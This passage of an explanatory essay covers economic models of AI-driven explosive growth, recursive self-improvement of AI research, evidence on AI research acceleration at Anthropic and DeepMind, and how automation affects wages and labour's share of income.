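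Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million systems with the brain's computing power, if the software were as efficient as the brain. The computing capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, and four more years at that pace would bring the number to nearly 280 million. The main doubt is about the software, because none that efficient exists yet.

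Cunningham expects capital to catch up with labour, so that output soon doubles every year too. For capital to double every year with a saving rate of 25%, each unit of capital would have to produce 4.2 units of output a year, about 18 times the present figure. The Cobb-Douglas function allows this because it lets any amount of labour make up for scarce machines. In practice, the capacity of a power station or a port limits its output, no matter how many AI systems operate it. The thought experiment is therefore better evidence of the pressure a doubling workforce would put on everything else than of how fast output would grow.

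Some economists doubt that intelligence is so valuable, since IQ is only loosely related to wages. Cunningham replies that his argument requires only more workers of ordinary ability.

### The conditions for growth to rise

For Trammell and Korinek, the main condition is that capital becomes a gross substitute for labour, meaning that the elasticity of substitution between them rises above one. In the extreme case of perfect substitutes, output is A·K + B·L, where K is capital, L is human labour, and A and B are their productivities. As capital accumulates, human labour contributes a shrinking share of output. Growth is then fast unless people save very little or A is very low. If researchers also keep raising A, the growth rate itself keeps rising, so the number of machines might, for example, double in one year and triple in the next.

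This could begin even if machines could only build more machines, because the stock of capital could still grow at s·A − d. Suppose it grew by 20% a year while consumer goods still required people, with a capital share of one third. Consumption would then grow by about 6.7% a year. Trammell and Korinek regard this as an edge case, because if the elasticity of substitution in consumer goods were even slightly below one, the need for human labour would hold consumption back.

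Runaway growth is also possible starting from an elasticity below one. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which activity generates data, and more data lets machines take over more tasks. In this model, accumulating only data or only capital gives finite growth, but accumulating both produces runaway growth.

Automation may become profitable even if AI gets no cheaper. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, a firm can spend its money on equipment for people or on robots that do the same work. With a capital share of one third, robots become worth building once capital per worker exceeds half the price of a robot. American workers have about $424,000 of capital each, by Erdil and Besiroglu's figures. A machine that could do everything an average worker does, and lasted as long as other capital, would therefore already be worth building at nearly $850,000. Rising wages raise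 this break-even price every year. But at that price the yield would be only about 0.09, and saving would not cover depreciation. Machines could therefore profitably replace workers long before they were cheap enough to make growth explosive.

Land and other natural resources remain when machines replace people. Trammell and Korinek assign them 5% of income, which leaves 95% for capital once labour's share has fallen to zero. Under the balanced growth formula from the first section, g = (TFP growth) / (1 − a), TFP growth of 1.33% a year produces long-run growth of 2% a year when capital's share, a, is one third, and almost 27% when it is 0.95.

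The economy could take a very long time to reach that rate. If full automation left the yield at one third, output growth in the same model would start at 4.5% a year, reach 10% after about 50 years and 20% after about 145. If automation immediately raised the yield to 1, growth would start at 20%. The long-run result is therefore a poor guide to the first decades, when growth depends on the cost of artificial workers.

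The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, calls the A·K model a "knife edge" because it gives steady growth only if doubling capital exactly doubles output. If the exponent on capital is slightly below one, returns diminish and growth eventually stops. This is correct, but it can take a long time. With an exponent of 0.95, no technical progress and an initial yield of 1, capital would increase more than 27,000 times, over about 70 years, before its growth rate fell from 20% to 10%.

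The Foundation for American Innovation also argues that technology and institutions, rather than the quantity of workers and machines, explain why some countries are rich. It cites as evidence that migrants from poor countries quickly close 40% or more of the wage gap when they move to the United States. This suggests that adding people to a poorly organised economy would not make it rich, but also that newcomers to a well-organised economy can be very productive. AI systems in the United States would be such newcomers.

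Trammell and Korinek report that the supply chains for robots and computers so far show little sign of machines driving a growth explosion.

### Three drivers and nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu identify three mechanisms that could each produce explosive growth. The first is the rapid expansion of the AI workforce. The second is research by AI, because higher output funds more artificial researchers, whose ideas make all the other inputs more productive. Doubling the inputs then more than doubles output, even if new ideas become harder to find. The third is a one-off jump in output when AI takes over most tasks in a short time. If 10% of tasks still needed people and the elasticity between tasks were 0.5, the formula from the previous section would give a hundredfold increase.

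They then assess nine objections and judge how likely each is to block explosive growth once AI can do nearly all human work.

| Objection | Their verdict | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Unlikely | Still open |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | Natural resources earn under 5% of income, with no clear rise |
| Automation is gradual | Unlikely | Success on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 41% in 13 months, but few people use AI at work every day |
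| AI is too hard to control or trust | Unlikely | Reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | Economists still rely on the same main estimate |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Gaps in GDP could hide a few tenths of a point a year |
| People prefer human services | Very unlikely | Hard to test until machines can provide most of them |
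| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | Very unlikely | No clear acceleration from AI so far |
| Physical laws limit output | Very unlikely | Unchanged |

They put the overall chance of explosive growth this century, given AGI, at about even. They don't multiply the nine risks together, because the objections behind them are related. If AI is good at solving problems, it will probably help with several obstacles at once.

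The largest change since 2023 is in the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which affects several of the objections. Erdil and Besiroglu thought values below one third were probably outside the plausible range, but Jones and Tonetti now prefer 0.3. At that value, if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, output could rise at most about sevenfold. A sevenfold rise amounts to growth of 22% a year over ten years, or 10% a year over twenty. The one-off jump therefore depends much more on the speed and extent of automation at this elasticity. The argument from cheap artificial workers is unaffected, because it assumes that they can do every task.

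### Epoch's GATE model

GATE links the cost of AI to growth in a single simulation. Investment pays for chips and research, which let companies train larger models and run more copies of them. Larger models can do more tasks, and the additional output pays for more investment. Epoch calls this "labor accumulation". The simulated economy gradually comes to behave like the A·K model.

In the model, output depends on ordinary capital and a combination of tasks, each done by people or AI. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6 by default. AI can do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025, and doing all of them requires a model trained with 10^36.5 calculations, adjusted for better software. That is about 60 billion times as many as in the largest training run Epoch knew of, and the plausible range covers eight powers of ten. Rapid expansion is expensive, partly because a chip factory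 takes about two years to build. The default settings include no limits from land or natural resources and no technical progress outside AI.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, find that growth in their default simulation may exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. For growth to exceed 30%, AI must be able to do 50% to 70% of tasks. They then added three obstacles: companies that capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors who are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers who never find other tasks. With these obstacles, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

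GATE has bottlenecks, as do the models in which bottlenecks keep growth modest. Most of the difference in their results comes from how fast AI takes over tasks. Suppose AI goes from doing 10% of tasks to doing 30%, at almost no cost, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. With GATE's default elasticity of 0.6 and the same stock of ordinary capital, output rises by about 51%. That is growth of 23% a year if the change takes two years, and about 2% a year if it takes twenty. With an elasticity of 0.3, the two-year figure falls to about 12%, so the elasticity matters, but less than the pace. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have historically taken over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year. At that rate, the change would take about 15 years.

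Automation is so fast in GATE because the simulated economy spends so much on it. A single planner decides how much everyone saves and invests, with no competing firms or market prices. In the default version, the planner knows in advance that full automation will work. It would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, almost a quarter of world output and about thirty times what companies were spending on US data centres in late 2026. Even with uncertain returns and lower rewards for research, it would have invested about 15% of world output.

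Potlogea and Ho see the gap partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They reason that AI could eventually do work that now earns people about $50 trillion a year, so getting there sooner is worth a great deal. They also admit that investors may see problems that the model leaves out. This second explanation seems at least as plausible, since the simulation omits the difficulty of building robots and the slow adoption of AI by firms. The default run also puts world growth at 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho considered extremely unlikely.

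They don't think all the omissions make GATE too optimistic. Some AI researchers criticise it for leaving out the possibility that AI will rapidly improve its own software. Faster technical progress elsewhere would also raise growth. GATE is therefore more useful for showing how growth depends on the pace of automation than for predicting that pace. With the added obstacles, its 12% is not far from the 15% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

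### Land, energy and minerals

An economy of self-replicating machines would still need space, power and materials. The table shows how long growth could continue if use of each resource rose in proportion to output.

| Resource and limit | Possible increase | Years at 20% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building on all habitable land | 67 times | 23 | 16 |
| Energy, up to 1% of the heat the Earth gives off | 100 times | 25 | 18 |
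| Energy, up to all sunlight reaching the surface | 5,000 times | 47 | 32 |

The figures for land come from Erdil and Besiroglu, and those for sunlight from Trammell and Korinek. Epoch uses the lower energy limit for computing in GATE because the waste heat from using more energy could damage the environment. These limits allow one or more decades of explosive growth, but not a century. Well before growth reached them, people would probably object to covering farmland and forests with buildings. More efficient machines would let growth last longer.

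The small share of income that goes to natural resources is weaker evidence than it seems that resources won't limit growth. Trammell and Korinek's result of almost 27% growth assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between resources and everything else, which keeps the share at 5%. If the supply of resources were fixed, output could never exceed 20 times its present level with an elasticity of 0.5, or 3.6 times with an elasticity of 0.3. Trammell and Korinek accept that low elasticities would eventually stop growth, but they note that estimates for energy are often well below one over short periods and rise over longer ones, as people find ways to use less. Supply isn't fixed either, because an economy with plenty of machines can build more solar panels. Energy is therefore more likely to slow growth during a sudden boom than to prevent it over several decades.

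In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in the magazine Asterisk, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about whether rare earth metals could also be a bottleneck. Besiroglu thinks a material can be a bottleneck only if it is vital, hard to replace and impossible to produce in much larger quantities. Rare earths probably don't meet the last condition. Trammell and Korinek point out that these metals are present in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy, companies can mine and refine more of them.

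### The time and permission to build

Erdil and Besiroglu expect construction delays to reduce growth only slightly. The A·K model suggests a larger effect. If machines take two years to build, the machines that start work today come from the investment of a smaller economy two years ago. For a delay of t years, growth becomes the solution of

g = s·A·e^(−g·t) − d

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. With s = 0.25, A = 1 and d = 0.05, growth falls from about 20% with no delay to 14% with a two-year delay and 10% with a five-year delay. Two years is about right for a chip factory, and the wait for some gas turbines already exceeds five. A shortage of skilled workers causes part of these delays, and artificial workers could relieve it. Erdil and Besiroglu also point to China, whose economy has sustained growth of around 10% and briefly reached about 15%. That is a useful precedent for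 rapid construction, but China could buy or copy equipment that other countries had already developed.

Matt Clancy, an economist, and Besiroglu discuss processes that depend more on time than on labour, such as growing crops, running clinical trials and testing rockets. Besiroglu suggests that a much richer economy could run hundreds of experiments at once and replace some of them with simulations. This would work better for rockets than for a drug whose effects take ten years to appear. Clancy expects many small obstacles, different in each industry, to combine to slow explosive growth. He doesn't expect any single one to prevent it. If AI can do most or all human tasks, he sees a 10% to 20% chance that growth will be ten times faster than in the past century for at least a decade. Besiroglu puts the chance at 65%.

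Of the obstacles they consider, Erdil and Besiroglu find it hardest to be confident about regulation. They compare AI to nuclear weapons rather than nuclear power, because countries have such strong reasons to acquire it. They also cite Britain's attempts, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the bans, and the government eventually repealed them. Besiroglu adds that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year, so enforcing limits on training would require more and more surveillance. Cunningham argues that the more AI could produce, the more people would gain by avoiding the rules.

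These arguments apply mostly to rules against developing or copying AI. An economy of self-replicating machines also needs power stations, mines, factories and data centres, which nobody can smuggle or hide. Governments already decide where companies may build them, often after years of environmental review. A country that wanted explosive growth could relax those rules, and rivalry with other countries might push it to do so. But a country that kept them could slow the growth of physical capital without controlling the software.

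## AI that does AI research

Planning rules can slow the construction of power stations and data centres, but better software can run on existing chips. If AI did the research that improves AI, each advance could bring the next one sooner, without any new factories. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. The mathematician Irving John Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In economic models, such an explosion can follow, but only under certain conditions.

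### The idea production function

Growth economists treat new ideas as the output of a production process, with research as the input:

(growth rate of technology) = c · R^m · A^(−b)

R is research effort, A is the level of technology and c is a constant. The exponent m measures how much additional effort speeds up progress. It is usually below one, because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent b measures how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have found the easy ones. If m is 0.6, doubling research effort raises growth by 52%. If b is 0.8, doubling the level of technology lowers growth by 43% for the same research effort.

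As long as people do the research, R depends on population and budgets. If AI does all of it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and the formula becomes

(growth rate of technology) = c · A^(m−b)

Growth accelerates if m is greater than b, stays constant if they are equal, and slows if m is smaller. In the table, m is 0.6 and the first doubling of A takes a year.

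| b | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 42 months | 20 years |

If b is 0.4, the formula gives infinitely good software after 7.7 years, but if b is 0.8, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. Fully automating research is therefore not enough to cause the intelligence explosion Good described.

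Past growth is some evidence of which case applies. When technology grows at a steady rate, the two forces balance, so m/b equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. For the whole economy, Korinek and colleagues use a ratio of 0.35, based on work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others. At that ratio, doubling the level of technology takes about seven times as much research, and growth would fade even if research effort rose in proportion to technology. AI software has improved much faster than most technologies, and estimates of its ratio fall on both sides of one.

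Past growth may also overstate what a sudden increase in the number of AI researchers could achieve, since human research teams grew gradually. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this problem. The philosopher Toby Ord points to another neglected factor, the time each cycle of AI improvement takes. If training and testing a new model always took at least three months, there could be at most four generations a year, however capable each one was. Ord concludes that growth towards infinity at a finite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

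### Several loops, and a model without the main one

AI could also improve chips, robots and the rest of the economy. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors in which advances in one speed up research in others. Better software makes chip designers more productive, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research, which raises output further. In the model, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if these feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns to ideas.

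Feedback between two sectors can accelerate growth even when neither sector's own feedback is strong enough to do so. For example, suppose a 1% advance in software increases yearly progress in software by 0.7% and in chips by 0.4%, while a 1% advance in chips increases yearly progress in chips by 0.7% and in software by 0.4%. A constant growth rate requires yearly progress to increase by 1% whenever the level of technology rises by 1%. A sector advancing alone falls short, because its yearly progress increases by only 0.7%. If both sectors advance by 1%, yearly progress in each increases by 1.1%, and growth accelerates.

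In a simulation fitted to recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that full automation of software research, combined with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity (infinite growth in the model) within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if machines take over the remaining tasks fast enough. But Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research, and much of the disagreement is about whether that will happen soon.

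Anton Korinek, who co-wrote that paper, is also the first author of the Anthropic Institute's working paper, in which AI barely speeds up research by 2030. Even in its extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. Research spending in the model is a share of GDP, so AI adds to research only by making the economy bigger. With GDP 32% higher, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10% larger (1.32 to the power 0.35 is 1.10), but that takes decades. For example, a 5% rise in GDP raises the growth of ideas from 1% a year to 1.05% at most.

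The Anthropic Institute's model also leaves out the most important feedback loop here, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. In the model, new ideas make people more productive but don't improve AI. The pace of AI progress is instead an input to each scenario, and it already includes any self-improvement. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. It is a reasonable estimate of how much a richer economy gains from a larger research budget, but it isn't evidence against recursive self-improvement.

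### Measuring the strength of the loop

The most direct attempt to measure the loop comes from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no additional chips or human researchers. Their condition is

(return to research) × (research gain from better AI) × (AI gain from better algorithms) > 1

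The return to research is the ratio m/b. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at one, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled every year. An algorithm is three times as efficient if it needs a third of the computing to reach the same ability. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that gain must double research effort, so each point must raise research effort by roughly 15%.

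The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points higher, and by April 2026 engineers at Anthropic thought AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, though it is getting stronger.

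This conclusion is fragile because the return to research depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The table keeps the other assumptions, including that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research (m/b) | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
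| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9% per point would already be enough to meet the threshold. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which the average would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be about 17% per point, above the threshold in every row except the first.

Other considerations make the loop look weaker. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. Faster engineers also don't raise research effort proportionally, because research needs chips for experiments. According to one estimate they cite, experiments took about 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If researchers and experimental computing had equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of one, ten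 times as many AI researchers on the same chips would multiply research effort by only 3.2. With a lower elasticity, the gain would soon reach a ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes how many research tasks AI can do from how much research it produces per unit of computing. Progress on either strengthens the loop, but greater efficiency is of little use for tasks that AI can't do at all.

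Better algorithms may also need more chips to be useful. Efficiency has improved faster for the largest models than for small ones, which suggests that some advances help only at scale. If so, automated research could stall until companies added more computing power. Some gains also have a fixed limit, because a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process it is good at and progress then slows until the other parts improve.

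The technologist Ramez Naam is more sceptical in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress, but he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, less than a doubling would be enough. Different estimates of how much AI helps researchers could explain this gap. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. A gain of 1.4 times over the same 16 points is 2% per point, which would make the loop about seven times too weak.

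Naam also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. That fits the idea production function, in which growth falls unless research effort keeps rising. His claim that there were no signs of acceleration looks weaker now, because the most detailed evidence against it came out six weeks after he published it in September 2026.

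### What two AI companies have found

That evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up on the main measure at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

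METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

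The assessment is good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at one leading company, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up will sustain itself. In the idea production function, a one-off increase in research effort also raises growth at once, but growth then gradually falls back as ideas become harder to find. With m at 0.6, research effort would have to rise about 3.2 times to double the pace of progress, and it would have to keep rising faster than before to hold that pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes the opposite view, noting that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That view could be right, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but either a one-off boost or a self-sustaining speed-up could explain a single change of pace.

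Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its internal index of AI ability had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing and organisational investment. The following month, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He used the term loosely, to mean AI helping to build its successors rather than doing all the research.

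The two statements from DeepMind are compatible if progress is getting harder, because AI could then account for a large part of each year's gains while the overall pace stayed the same, as Naam suggests. An interview is also a less careful source than a measurement. The difference between the companies is harder to explain, because they use different indices and neither has published enough data for a direct comparison. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper, gives a reason to look beyond single companies, because in its model advances that spread between organisations can make the whole field's progress self-amplifying even when no single organisation's progress is.

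### From delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion

In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart showing how far it had automated its development work. Some readers took it as a sign that an intelligence explosion was near. Narayanan replied on Substack, under the name aisnakeoil, that these readers were treating six different things as one. The table gives a plain reading of his terms, with the evidence for each.

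| Term | Meaning | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task delegation | A researcher gives AI a task and uses the result | Routine at AI companies |
| Task automation | AI completes the task without help | About 12% of code changes at DeepMind |
| Process automation | AI runs a whole project, including the choice of tasks | Agents do badly at open-ended research |
| Faster progress | Better models arrive sooner | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, no significant change at DeepMind |
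| Recursive self-improvement | AI builds its own successor | OpenAI says the fully autonomous form isn't happening |
| Intelligence explosion | Each generation speeds up the next | The loop is probably still too weak |

Narayanan argues that none of these guarantees the next. He cites software engineering, where AI came to write nearly all the code at many companies without making engineers obsolete. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify clearly, while people keep the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. He also notes that individual researchers have been getting more productive for years while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and warns that AI could make this worse if everyone uses similar models and arrives at similar ideas.

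METR's findings suggest that progress at Anthropic sped up while people were still doing the work between tasks, so acceleration doesn't require full automation. Narayanan wants people to keep doing that work so they can stay in control, and he thinks regulating a fully closed loop would be better than limiting computing.

In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan said that recursive self-improvement could mean very different things. At one extreme, an AI system proposes small changes to a model's design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide who contribute ideas to AI. He thinks the near-term version could make AI much faster and cheaper, because speed and cost are easy to check. He doubts it would make AI more creative, because nobody knows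 how to test creativity well.

### What the mathematical proofs change

Narayanan's example of the creativity he found missing in language models was the sudden insight that connects two seemingly unrelated fields. He said they seemed "nowhere close" to it, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas such as problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He presented this as a hypothesis that needed testing, and it soon faced a severe test in mathematics.

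On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension.

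In November, an OpenAI proof established that the fastest way to multiply two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026).

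These results are more than a few narrow exceptions. Specialists had failed for decades to solve some of the problems, and the answer on matrix multiplication contradicted what many of them believed. The general claim that AI lacks creative insight no longer holds, at least in mathematics. Narayanan's distinction between work that is easy to check and work that isn't has held up better. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a model can try thousands of approaches and discard the failures. OpenAI's model had received about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. That is a remarkable rate for open problems, but researchers without a reliable checker would have to sort the good results from the bad.

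Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, links the recent gains to a training method that rewards models for answers a program can verify. He also describes a study in which researchers gave AI agents questions without such answers, taken from unpublished papers submitted to a leading conference. The papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but did badly at the rest, making poor use of feedback and continuing with approaches that had clearly failed. The study dates from the summer, before the autumn's proofs, and Narayanan himself thinks AI may soon overcome such weaknesses.

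AI research falls somewhere between mathematics and this kind of open-ended work. It is easy to check whether a new algorithm trains a model more cheaply, though the check may need an expensive experiment. It is much harder to judge whether the model has become better at advising a patient or managing a project. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate on their own, in which case mathematics and software would advance very quickly while most other work changed slowly. This might barely raise GDP, since even unlimited free software would add only about 2% in Jones and Tonetti's calculation.

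Outside computing, the time physical experiments take also limits how fast research can go. Clinical trials, for example, would still take years however quickly AI designed new drugs. This part of Narayanan's argument doesn't depend on any limit to AI's creativity, so the proofs don't refute it. It applies less to robots or chip design, where experiments take days or months.

A narrow acceleration could also turn into a broad one. For instance, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system trying to raise its test scores could discover how to learn from a few examples and keep learning on the job. AI could then pick up the unwritten knowledge of a hospital or a law firm much as a new employee does, and one of the main obstacles to adoption would shrink quickly. The proofs make such a discovery by AI easier to imagine than it was in July.

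## Wages, ownership and demand when machines earn most income

If an AI could learn any job the way a new employee does, it would compete with every worker, including those who moved into new jobs to escape it. Most economists who model an economy with such an AI expect labour's share of income to fall towards zero. They disagree about whether wages would fall too, and the answer affects who could afford what the machines make.

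### What it costs to copy a worker

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that a finite amount of compute can reproduce any kind of work and that the supply of compute keeps growing. Suppose a year of someone's work takes 10,000 chip-hours at $1 each. No firm would pay that person much more than $10,000, because renting the chips would be cheaper. If the wage were $8,000, firms could save $2,000 by hiring the person and freeing the chips for something else, and competition between firms would push the wage back up toward $10,000.

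Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, moving goods and advancing science, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and live performance, which doesn't. A fixed number of people can't keep up with a growing economy, so compute eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, possibly alongside people. Some supplementary work is left entirely to people, but it pays less than the compute needed to do it would cost. For example, if the compute needed to do a potter's work for a year cost $50,000 and customers would pay only $30,000 for the pots, the potter would keep the job and earn $30,000.

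Once compute can do all the bottleneck work, people and chips add to output separately. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work,

Y = A · (Q + H)

Q is the amount of compute, H is the compute needed to replace all the workers, and A is the output from one unit of compute. The labour share is H / (Q + H). If it takes 10,000 chip-hours to replace each of 100 workers, A is $1 per chip-hour, and the economy has another million chip-hours, workers receive half of all income. With another 99 million chip-hours instead, they receive 1%, although each of them still earns $10,000.

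Even after AGI arrived, AI systems could take years to outnumber human workers. On Trammell and Korinek's figures, there were enough chips for 10 million artificial workers in early 2026, and that number doubles every ten months. At that rate, AI systems would match the world's human workforce after about seven years and outnumber it 99 to 1 after another five and a half.

Restrepo also proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as before. Any group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If that were worth more than they earn in the AGI economy, moving them there would raise total output, and in competitive markets they would already have moved. So if every wage fell from $60,000 to $10,000, prices would have to fall by at least the same proportion.

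The proof covers wages as a whole, so some workers can still lose. It also holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. A real zone without AGI would need land, tools and energy, and would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AGI to help expand the supply of these resources.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

Workers' pay can rise while labour's share of income falls. If output grows from 100 to 150 and labour's share drops from 66% to 50%, workers' total pay rises from 66 to 75. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that this has been happening. Autor and Kausik show that wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends on how much capital each worker has, and they estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve countries they studied. They also estimate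 that the falling labour share accounts for 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) shows how the same process can later reverse. Machines that take over a task push wages up by raising output, but also push them down by crowding workers into the remaining tasks. New capital helps workers because it makes the remaining human tasks relatively scarcer. The outcome therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds compared with investment.

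The table applies their formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. At the start, machines can do 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income. Each entry gives the wage as a multiple of its starting level.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital unchanged | Capital doubled | Capital ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.00 | 1.46 | 2.1 |
| 70% | 0.83 | 1.56 | 3.2 |
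| 80% | 0.44 | 1.19 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 0.37 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With enough capital, workers can do very well while machines take over nine tenths of all tasks. At full automation, the wage falls to 36% of its starting level regardless of how much capital there is. If capital stays unchanged, the wage already falls to that level when machines can do about 82% of tasks.

This result is consistent with Restrepo's because the two start from different economies. In Korinek and Suh's model, 36% of the starting wage is exactly what a worker would produce with no machines at all. Workers lose their machinery because a unit of capital earns 0.14 a year before automation and 0.5 afterwards without any workers, so nobody would lend it to them at the old price. Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no compute, so his workers have no cheap machinery to lose. Workers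 today use a great deal of machinery, so I expect real economies to be closer to Korinek and Suh's starting point, which would make Restrepo's guarantee weak.

The economy as a whole still gains. If output starts at 100 and capital doesn't change, full automation raises output to 131, while wages fall from 66 to 23 and capital income rises from 34 to 108. Krugman recounts that the economist David Ricardo reached a similar conclusion about machinery two centuries ago. Economists still debate whether Ricardo was right about the Industrial Revolution.

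Korinek and Suh simulate four futures:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise along with output, at about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Full automation in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
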